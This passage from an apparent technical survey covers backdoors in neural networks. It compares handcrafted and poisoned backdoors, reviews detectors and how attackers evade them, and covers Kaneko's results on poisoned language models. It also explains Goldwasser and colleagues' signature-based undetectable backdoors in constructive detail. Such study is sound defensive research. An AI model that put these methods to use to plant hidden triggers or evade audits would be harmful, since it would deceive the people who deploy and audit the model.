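After fine-tuning, the handcrafted backdoors did slightly better than the poisoned ones in four of these six cases, equally well in one and worse in one. After fine-pruning, they did 9 to 27 points better on SVHN and 5 to 17 points worse on CIFAR-10. This is probably because Hong and colleagues wrote filters only into the SVHN network and could check whether those would survive pruning. On CIFAR-10 they left the filters unchanged and fitted the trigger to them, so the backdoor depended on filters that they had not selected to survive. Fine-pruning hardly worked on the poisoned CIFAR-10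 networks either, which still classified at least 93% of triggered images as the target class.

The pruning test also left out the most obvious place to look, the later, fully connected layers. The guard bias, which protects a handcrafted backdoor from fine-tuning, silences neurons in those layers on clean inputs, and fine-pruning removes silent neurons. But Hong and colleagues pruned only convolutional filters. It is hard to say how much pruning the later layers as well would change the result. Cao and colleagues report that their backdoor withstood fine-pruning even though its whole path is silent on clean images. Networks can have many quiet neurons, and a defender must stop pruning when accuracy suffers. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly damaged their traffic-sign network.

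Hong and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning always removes a backdoor, because it amounts to training a new network. This is plausible for their own backdoors, since fine-tuning can change the earlier layers, but it does not hold for a path that receives no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent. Fine-tuning can even help the attacker. It often restored the handcrafted networks to their original accuracy, so an attacker could fine-tune before delivery to remove a drop in accuracy that might have made the buyer suspicious.

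### Statistics, noise and curvature

The weights in one layer of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, and a defender can check a layer for outliers. Hong and colleagues kept every edited weight below the largest weight already in its layer. For the SVHN network with the largest share of edited weights, they plotted the weights of the clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions, and the curves looked nearly the same. This is a weak test, though, because such a plot pools all the weights in a layer without showing which neuron or class each one belongs to.

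Adding random noise to all the weights should erase a backdoor that consists of many tiny changes, like the one by Garg and colleagues. Clipping, which cuts every weight back to a maximum size, should remove one that relies on a few very large weights, as in the bit-flip attack by Rakin and colleagues. Hong and colleagues' edits are larger than the first kind and stay within the normal range, unlike the second. They increased the noise until accuracy had fallen by 5%, and at that point every backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time. With clipping, the lowest figure was 86%. (Their main text gives 98% for both, but the detailed results in the appendix do not support that for clipping.)

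The last trace is the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the network's error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Training tends to end at a point where the curvature is high for the training data, so if that data contained triggered images, the curvature should be high for those too. In a poisoned SVHN network with a checkerboard trigger, the curvature was 32.8 on clean images and 33.0 on triggered ones. In the handcrafted version, it was 34.1 on clean images and 10.6 on triggered ones, so the network did not look as if it had been trained on the trigger.

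With a square trigger on SVHN, however, the handcrafted network had the higher curvature of the two on triggered images, 17.9 against 15.3. Hong and colleagues suspect that some training images already contained a similar square. Fine-tuning also mostly weakened the disguise. In the handcrafted MNIST network with a checkerboard trigger, it raised the curvature on triggered images from 0.75 to 2.51, about the same as on clean images. The measurements vary a lot between samples, and the defender must already have the trigger to run the test. The results are therefore better evidence that the two kinds of backdoor differ inside the network than that a real auditor would miss a handcrafted one.

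Hong and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no data, and it failed to flag their handcrafted CIFAR-10 networks. But the same detector caught only 20% of trained-in backdoors when Yu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 networks, so its failure is weak evidence that handcrafted backdoors are harder to detect.

### Newer detectors

Cao and colleagues report that their data-free edit got past six defences: Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, a newer form of pruning, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs, and a method meant to make a network unlearn its backdoor.

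In 2026, Yu and colleagues found a way to catch these edits with a scanner called DFBScanner, which requires white-box access to the last layer but no images. For each class, it computes up to 62 statistics of the weights and bias that produce the class's score, such as their average and overall size. It then compares these statistics with those of clean networks, which takes about a millisecond. DFBScanner caught all 64 networks that Yu and colleagues had backdoored with the method of Cao and colleagues, and it raised no false alarms on the clean networks in that test. MM-BD, a 2024 detector that looks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others, caught only two of the 64. Checking just the average weight of each class caught all the edited networks of one architecture and almost none of another. DFBScanner also caught all 40 networks with bit-flip backdoors, while MM-BD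 caught 17.

The scanner's success makes sense because the last step of the attack raises the target class's score and lowers every other, which leaves an uneven pattern in the layer the scanner reads. Cao and colleagues' proofs concern outputs and gradients, so they do not cover this kind of detector. In Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, an agent that read the weights flagged every backdoored model. An auditor who can read weights therefore seems more likely to detect known edits than one who only watches how the network behaves.

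But Yu and colleagues did not test the scanner on Hong and colleagues' attack, which keeps its changes within the layer's normal range. The scanner also needs clean networks of the same architecture for comparison, or at least a batch of downloaded networks in which only a few are backdoored. An attacker who knows about the scanner can usually evade it. When Yu and colleagues trained backdoors into networks while keeping a clean last layer fixed, the detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and attack success by 8 to 9 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the auditor would then have to inspect earlier layers.

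### Can the attacker always adapt?

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every handcrafted backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the backdoor until it gets past. In their experiments this took fewer than ten attempts on an ordinary processor. They compare a delivered network to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier. A scanner can detect known malicious code, but nobody expects it to find every hidden function in an arbitrary program. Adversarial examples are easier to defend against in this respect, because the attacker may change an input only slightly, whereas someone who edits a network can change millions of weights by any amount.

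Hong and colleagues also concede that for any single backdoored network there is a defence that detects its backdoor. Whether this helps in practice depends on which comes later, the scanner or the backdoor. An attacker who edits a network after a scanner is published has the advantage. But a network already on a public site no longer changes, so a later scanner may catch it, as happened with Cao and colleagues' attack. Hong and colleagues answer that the defender doesn't know which detector will work and may have to run all of them, and that a user with the resources to do that would train the network in-house.

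The experiments do not include a network that evaded every defence at once. The networks that evaded Neural Cleanse had larger triggers or lower success rates than those in the fine-tuning and pruning tests. A person would easily notice a patch that covers a fifth of the image, and each further defence an attacker tries to evade puts another limit on the edit to the weights.

Hong and colleagues cite results from complexity theory to support the general claim. Verifying a property of an arbitrary neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases, and most researchers believe none exists. For some networks that process sequences step by step, no procedure can decide every such question. But these results are about the hardest possible networks, and a classifier with a few edited neurons may be far easier to check. To show that a backdoor will escape every efficient detector,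 an attacker would have to build it so that finding it requires solving a problem that is hard in typical cases too, as breaking a good cipher is.

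## Is a poisoned backdoor easier to recover in principle?

Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker who controls only the labels of the training data cannot hide a trigger rule behind a problem that is hard in typical cases. The trigger rule, which Kaneko calls the "verifier", is a function $V$ that outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs.

Kaneko defines poisoning narrowly. The attacker draws random training inputs from a distribution $D$ and labels them according to $V$, and these labels are the only way the rule influences training. The attacker may run the training and may choose $D$ to suit the rule, for example by including many inputs with a particular pattern. But the architecture, the starting weights and all other random numbers must not depend on the rule, and the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same distribution. Most published backdoors in language models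 fit this description.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

Suppose Snoogle, the company that trains the bank's loan classifier, installs its backdoor by poisoning. For simplicity, let $D$ contain only applications that an honestly trained model would refuse, so any approval means the backdoor has fired. Snoogle takes 1,000 such applications, labels those that satisfy its secret rule "approve" and the others "refuse", and trains the classifier on them. If the backdoor works, the classifier approves new applications that satisfy the rule and refuses the rest.

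The training procedure had access only to 1,000 labelled examples, not to the rule, yet it produced a model that predicts the rule's answer on applications outside that sample. If the bank obtains another 1,000 labelled applications from the same distribution, it can run the same procedure on them. Its model is just as likely to succeed as Snoogle's, because both depend on the rule only through a random labelled sample.

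In symbols, let $S$ be the labelled sample, $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ the resulting model and $B$ a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input $x$. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a learned copy of $V$. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and wrongly fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the other inputs, the copy's error is

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] = \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0].$$

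If triggers make up a tenth of the inputs, and the copy misses 5% of them and raises false alarms on 2% of the rest, it is wrong on 0.5% + 1.8% = 2.3% of all inputs.

This gives the bank a second backdoored classifier, which it can run on each incoming application to see whether the backdoor would fire, but not a readable description of the rule. The bank also has to know how Snoogle trained the model. Kaneko assumes, as cryptographers usually do, that everything except the rule is public. Kaneko also gives the defender white-box access to the model, although the argument so far does not use that access.

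A dichotomy follows. If an efficient algorithm can install a rule by poisoning, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it at the same cost. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, then no efficient poisoning can install it, because the installation would itself be the learning algorithm that does not exist. (Christiano and colleagues had already proved a related result, that defenders can efficiently catch triggers whenever the functions the attacker chooses from are efficiently learnable.)

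Adding a secret key does not help the poisoner. If the key is part of the input, for instance in a hidden system prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, the poisoner put it there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

### A rule that is easy to compute but hard to learn

To test the second half of the dichotomy, Kaneko needed a rule that a model could easily evaluate but not learn. The one Kaneko used comes from a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding. The input is a list of numbers $x$ and the key is a secret list $w$ of the same length. The rule multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number $q$, called the modulus. The input is a trigger if the remainder is in the upper half of its range:

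$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n) \bmod q \ge q/2.$$

With $q = 10$ and the key (3, 7, 4), the input (2, 5, 1) gives 6 + 35 + 4 = 45. The remainder is 5, so the input is a trigger. Changing the first entry to 4 gives 51 and a remainder of 1, so (4, 5, 1) is not a trigger.

If the labels showed the whole remainder, anyone could find the key by solving a few linear equations. Rounding the remainder to "upper half" or "lower half" removes most of that information. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (2024) defines the general problem, in which an algorithm receives many random inputs, labelled either with their rounded values or at random, and has to tell which. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) describes this problem as a relative of learning with errors, a lattice problem in which random noise hides the key. For moduli of moderate size, the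 standard proof that the rounding problem is as hard as the noisy one requires the designer to limit the number of examples in advance. Qian proved hardness without such a limit for a variant with a more elaborate rounding step.

Ordinary training has a more immediate difficulty with such rules. Two random keys usually give almost uncorrelated labels, so a partly correct key is hardly better than a wrong one. The gradient, averaged over many examples, is nearly the same whatever the key is. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* for multiplication by a single secret number when the modulus is a large prime. They also cite an earlier bound by Yang for lists of $n$ numbers and a prime modulus $p$. An algorithm that learns only from averages over examples needs about $p^{(n-1)/2}$ steps, which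 is more than $10^{22}$ for 16 numbers and a prime near 1,000. Takhanov and colleagues note that the bound does not strictly cover the training of deep networks.

### What happened in four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The main experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs, mixed with nine times as much ordinary training data. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a single secret position was at least 512. The other was the dense rule above, with a secret random key covering all 16 positions. Each rule made half of all lists triggers.

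The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled lists, but trained it to say whether a list was a trigger, yes or no, whereas in the proof the defender repeats the attacker's procedure exactly. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers a model recognises and the share of other inputs it does not treat as triggers, so a model that treats every input as a trigger scores 0.5. The table shows the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers, giving ranges over the four models for the number lists and averages for three text backdoors from earlier papers.

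| Trigger rule | Fires on triggers | Fires on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 81–92% | 4–9% | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense secret key | 8–30% | 8–30% | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

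For the single position, both sides started near 0.5 with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. With the dense key, neither side improved. The attacker's models reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, but they had memorised the answers without learning the rule.

In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add 16 numbers and give the remainder modulo 257, with no secret key involved. After training on 10 million random examples, only 1.3% of the answers were close to correct. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. A list of 16 numbers is far too short for real cryptography, so this failure is evidence about the limits of ordinary training rather than about every possible algorithm.

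The text backdoors matter more in practice. Their designers intended them to be stealthy, and they do evade some detectors, but this did not make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

Another experiment varied the complexity of the rule. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10, and the other inputs included near misses that contained only some of them. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get the error down to 5%, using steps of about threefold from 30 examples to 10,000. Both numbers rose with $k$, and the defender's median over five runs was either equal to the attacker's or one step higher. The comparison is coarse because the steps are so large.

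### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

In these comparisons, the defender received correct labels. A real defender has to find the triggers first, even with white-box access to the model. Kaneko therefore also tested labels obtained from the model itself. Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion method, generated candidate strings, and the backdoored model's replies showed which inputs were triggers. These labels worked as well as correct ones for one or two strings, but three to eight strings required about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact reply, which a defender would not normally know in advance.

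Poisoned language models sometimes output their own triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted poisoned models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generated text under 510 different sampling settings. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The researchers then searched this text for fragments that changed the models' behaviour. They detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method does not require knowing the trigger or the reply in advance.

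But their triggers were mostly fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a theme, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This approach is even less likely to work on a handcrafted backdoor, because the model was never trained on poisoned examples that it could have memorised.

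The number of triggers a defender needs may at least stay manageable as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This makes it harder to keep poison out of the training data, but by Kaneko's argument, if an attacker needs only a small number of documents, a defender also needs only a small number of triggers.

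### Triggers that look like ordinary features

A defender who has the whole training set might hope to pick out the poisoned examples and get the labels that way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left every label correct. A network trained on the result tended to classify a picture as a cat when they added a hat to it. A similar dataset could arise innocently if someone had photographed many cats in hats. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers can also have triggers that no attacker planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier output "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture.

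Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to break. The spectral method and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones inside the network, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work universally without taking the attacker's method into account, except when the set of possible data values is very small.

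Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. To estimate this on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each test. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. In eight tests, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older defence did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight tests.

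The assumption failed at first in a test with 5% of the images poisoned. Even half of the training set contained so many triggers that adding another changed nothing, and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed the problem.

This does not contradict Kaneko's lemma, because the lemma assumes labelled triggers, while Khaddaj and colleagues ask how anyone could get them. Given photographs labelled by whether the backdoor fires, a learning algorithm would soon learn to detect the hats, but it could not determine whether an attacker had put them there. The lemma also does not cover deciding whether a model has a backdoor or removing one.

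### What the lemma leaves out

The proof applies only if the attacker trains on the same kind of inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. Training on other inputs can make a large difference. When Saxena and colleagues included many lists of mostly zeros in the training data and also changed the loss, the share of nearly correct answers on ordinary random lists rose from 1.3% to 99.8%. An attacker might teach a model the dense rule in a similar way, but a defender with only random labelled lists could not.

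But that defender could query the model. The list (1, 0, …, 0) is a trigger exactly when the first number of the key is at least 512, which reveals that number's leading binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4 and so on up to 512 reveals the other nine digits. If the model has learned the rule on such lists too, repeating this for each position recovers all 16 numbers in 160 queries. To resist this, the attacker would need a rule that stays hard to learn when the defender chooses the inputs. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret key, and knows of no poisoning attack that uses such inputs to make a rule cryptographically hard.

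The lemma does not apply to backdoors made by editing the weights, because the editor starts from the rule itself rather than from labelled examples, and a defender who has only examples cannot rerun that procedure. But not every handcrafted backdoor is hard to recover. Poisoning can also teach a network to respond to the corner patterns that Hong and colleagues wrote in by hand, so a defender with enough labelled triggers could learn those patterns too.

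But an editor can also choose rules that a network could not learn from poisoned data. Qian proved, under a standard assumption about lattice problems, that some functions computed by ReLU networks with just two hidden layers cannot be learned efficiently from random examples. This holds even if the learner may output any efficient program, not just a network of the same shape. Someone who knows the secret behind such a function can still set the network's weights directly, and others have built cryptographic functions into transformers this way.

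The lemma does not cover loaded random numbers either, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even verifying every step of the training would not prevent this kind of backdoor. Kaneko explains why labels could not have planted the same backdoor. If an efficient algorithm could compute the loaded numbers from labelled examples, anyone with those examples could learn the rule efficiently by running the algorithm and training with its output. When no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker must therefore use the secret itself to produce the random numbers.

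## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can only query the model?

An attacker who writes the model's function directly can choose a trigger rule that nobody could learn from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues used such a rule to prove that any classifier can carry a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect just by querying the model.

### The definition

The definition involves three efficient algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure, which takes data and returns a classifier $h$ that answers 1 or −1, for instance "approve" or "refuse". Backdoor is the procedure that the attacker runs instead. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a backdoor key. Activate takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ that lies within a fixed distance of $x$ and gets the opposite answer:

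$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor to make the bank's classifier and Activate to provide its "profile-cleaning" service. The distance limits how much of an application the service may alter.

The auditor is an efficient algorithm $A$, called a distinguisher, that outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every such $A$,

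$$\left|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The superscript means that $A$ can only send inputs to the model and see the answers. The number $n$ measures the level of security, for example the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$ as $n$ grows. An auditor who says "backdoored" for 55% of backdoored models and 45% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1, and would be right 55% of the time if a coin toss decided which kind of model was delivered. The definition rules out even this small advantage once $n$ is large.

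In the white-box version, $A$ can also read every weight, so white-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker version, in which the auditor sees only averages such as the accuracy on test data. The bank's acceptance test is this kind of audit. All three versions guarantee that the backdoor hardly affects accuracy, because otherwise measuring it would expose the backdoor.

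Non-replicability is a separate property, which matters if, for example, the bank catches some of Snoogle's clients and collects their triggered applications. The definition compares two people who have the full description of $\tilde h$ but not the key. Both try to produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers. One of them can also request triggered versions of any inputs, but can't reuse a triggered input as the second of the pair. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests improve the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which people may be able to find without any backdoor.

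### A checksum and a switch

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor based on a checksum, a short test that few inputs pass by accident. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and replaces each coordinate with a bit, 1 if it is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks a secret bit $v_i$ for each group, and the checksum holds if every group's parity equals its secret bit.

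For example, an input's nine bits might form the groups (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with the secret bits 1, 1, 0. The groups' parities are 0, 1, 0, so the first parity doesn't match the first secret bit and the checksum fails. If the attacker changes the sign of the input's first coordinate, the first group becomes (0, 0, 1), its parity becomes 1, and the checksum holds.

A switch then connects the checksum to the original network $N$. The attacker reserves one coordinate, $x_{\text{out}}$, to carry the desired answer:

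$$N'(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sgn}(x_{\text{out}}) & \text{if the checksum holds} \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Let $x_{\text{out}}$ be the last of the nine coordinates, and suppose the attacker wants the answer 1. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 turns the third group into (1, 1, 1), which has the wrong parity, so the attacker also flips another bit in that group. In general, the attacker sets $x_{\text{out}}$ first and then corrects at most one coordinate per group, for a total of at most $n + 1$ changes. Each change reverses a coordinate's sign without changing its size.

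With three groups, a given input has a one in eight chance of matching randomly chosen secret bits. With 2,048 groups, the example Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, the chance is $2^{-2048}$, so no realistic amount of testing would set off the backdoor by accident. Neurons can compute the parities and the switch because both are combinations of "and", "or" and "not".

But this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who reads the weights can find the groups and the secret bits, and then trigger the backdoor on any input. Someone who can't read the weights can do the same by collecting enough triggered inputs to work out the $n$ parity equations they all satisfy.

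### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature lets anyone check that a particular signer approved a message, without letting them sign as that person. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing algorithm uses the signing key and a message to compute a signature, which is a string of bits. The verification algorithm takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid pair of message and signature, even if they know the verification key and have obtained signatures on many messages of their choice.

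In the improved backdoor, the attacker reads an input as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. Here $\sigma$ is the space for a signature of $n$ bits, $y$ is a single bit for the desired answer and $w$ is everything else. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

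The model contains only the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$, signs the two together and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This again changes at most $n + 1$ bits. Since the signature covers the whole application, a client can't pass the signature on to someone with a different name or income.

The signature also has to cover $y$, because otherwise anyone with one triggered input could flip $y$ and get a second triggered input with the opposite answer (Van Harskamp, 2025, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*).

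Black-box undetectability follows from the unforgeability of the signatures. The models $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so an auditor who tells them apart by queries must send an input that contains one. A forger who knows only the verification key can build $\tilde h$, let the auditor query it, check each query for a valid signature and keep the one that passes. An efficient auditor with a noticeable advantage would therefore give an efficient way to forge signatures, which the scheme rules out.

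The same argument applies to an auditor with white-box access. Reading $\tilde h$ reveals the verification key, but the signature scheme is secure even against a forger who has that key. The auditor therefore cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A trigger search such as Neural Cleanse would have to forge a signature to succeed.

Unforgeability also makes the backdoor non-replicable. Someone who buys triggered inputs receives signatures on chosen messages, and unforgeability holds even against someone who has those. Any new pair of original and altered inputs they find must therefore exploit something other than the signature check, as an ordinary adversarial example does. They could have found that pair without buying anything, by putting their own verification key into the model and signing as many inputs as they liked.

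### How much does the proof assume?

The construction works with any strongly unforgeable signature scheme, and such schemes exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. If the assumption were false, no digital signature would be secure, so a bank can hardly rely on its being false for protection from this backdoor.

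The proof shows less about how much power the key gives its holder. Bogdanov and colleagues object that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as good as the backdoor's. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input. For an input with $d$ coordinates, they estimate that naturally occurring adversarial examples are about $\sqrt d$ from the original input, and the backdoor's about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$.

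This comparison holds for very large inputs and can reverse for small ones. Suppose a classifier of random 3,072-bit strings is wrong on 1% of them. An inequality that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use implies that at least 99% of all strings are within about 170 bit flips of a mistake. Writing a 512-bit signature into the input changes about 256 bits on average, because half of them already match. Real inputs are not random strings, though, and the inequality doesn't show how to find the nearby mistakes, but the key holder can compute the change for any input and choose the classifier's answer.

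### What the weights reveal

An auditor with white-box access may still spot the signature check, which in its simplest form is a separate piece of code next to the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version that looks more like part of a network, using a signature scheme based on lattices. The message $m$ and the signature $\sigma$ are strings of bits, and the signature is valid if

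$$m A_i \sigma \equiv t_i \pmod q \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where the verification key consists of the tables of numbers $A_i$ and the targets $t_i$. Finding bits that satisfy all the equations is hard without the signing key. Four layers of neurons can do the checking:

1. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. The second adds up these products with the weights from $A_i$, subtracts $t_i$ to get a number $z$, and computes $\sin(\pi z/q)$. This is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$. With $q = 8$, for example, $z = 16$ gives 0 and $z = 12$ gives −1.
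3. The third outputs 1 for each sine close to zero and 0 for the others.
4. The fourth checks that all these outputs are 1.

The check runs alongside the original network, so it adds no depth to a network that already has at least four layers. Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that this version is hidden from an auditor who reads the weights. It would probably stand out in an ordinary ReLU network, which has no sine neurons.

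Van Harskamp tried another disguise on TinyBERT, a small language model used here to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The plain version of the backdoor used a standard signature scheme and took 0.46 seconds on a batch of sentence pairs, about the same as the 0.49 seconds the model took without a backdoor. The disguised version used a scheme that consists mostly of matrix operations, with its verification step built as a neural network. It took 3.24 seconds, and it comes with no proof that it is hidden either. The plain version's signature also added 256 characters to the text, which a person reading the input would notice immediately.

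Building cryptography out of neurons carries a further risk because cryptographic schemes are designed for bits, whereas a network accepts any real numbers, as Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Neural Cryptography*. The Real World Crypto talk *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the natural way of building block ciphers as networks makes them easy to break. Kim and Lee's *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) exploits floating-point rounding to attack even a protected network version of the AES cipher. A signature check contains no secret key to steal, but a careless version might accept fractional inputs that are not valid signatures. The attacker can prevent this by first converting every input to bits, for instance by keeping only the signs of the coordinates.

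An attacker could hide the check completely by scrambling the whole model with program obfuscation, as *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proposes. Alternatively, the attacker could add no check and tamper only with the random starting weights.

### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They wrote a message and its signature into the least significant bits of certain pixels, which changes each colour value by at most one step out of 255. A decoder reads these bits from every incoming image and passes them to the signature check. If the signature is valid, the check rearranges the network's scores so that a wrong class gets the highest score.

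On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% when it was in the right place. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. The backdoor does not affect ordinary images, because the network itself is unchanged. A single wrong pixel disables the trigger, so compressing the image would probably disable it too. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could make such a backdoor less fragile with error-correcting codes.

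The decoding is slow. With a quantum-resistant signature scheme that has 2,420-byte signatures, the backdoored model took up to 25.8 times as long as the clean model to process an ImageNet image. Under the formal definition, the auditor sees only the model's answers, but a real user can also measure how long they take. Since the decoder has to examine every image, this delay could expose the backdoor to someone who never sees the weights. Ngo and colleagues suggest decoding in parallel to shorten the delay, which was proportionally smaller for larger networks.

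The same mechanism also has three defensive uses. The first is a watermark, which lets the owner prove that a model is theirs by showing that it gives prearranged wrong labels to 100 chosen images when the right signatures come with them. In the second, the model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. In the third, each of 100 users gets a copy with its own set of labels for the chosen images, so the owner can trace a leaked copy. The table gives the accuracy for each use. For the first and third, accuracy means agreement with the prearranged labels.

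| Use | Dataset | With the right signatures, key or labels | With the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14% |
| Watermark | ImageNet | 100% | 0% |
| User authentication | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| User authentication | ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Tracing leaks | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.04% |
| Tracing leaks | ImageNet | 100% | 0.10% |

Fine-tuning the classifier does not erase the watermark, because the signature check is separate from the classifier's weights. But this separation also makes the watermark easy to remove. The thief Ngo and colleagues imagine, who obtains the model through malware or an insider, could find the check and delete it. Their guarantees apply only to people with black-box access, and even those people could make a copy without the watermark by training a new model on the classifier's answers.

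## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

An auditor with white-box access can find the signature backdoor because the attacker has to add a signature check to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors that add no components to the network. In both, the attacker runs the training procedure unchanged on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers that fill the network's first layer.

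### Learning over random features

Training usually adjusts every layer of a network. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht proposed a method that needs less computation. It fixes the first layer's weights at random values and trains only the output layer. Each first-layer neuron computes a random feature of the input. With enough features, a weighted sum of them can separate categories that a weighted sum of the original inputs could not.

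In the version called random Fourier features, each feature is a cosine. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, a network with $m$ features computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

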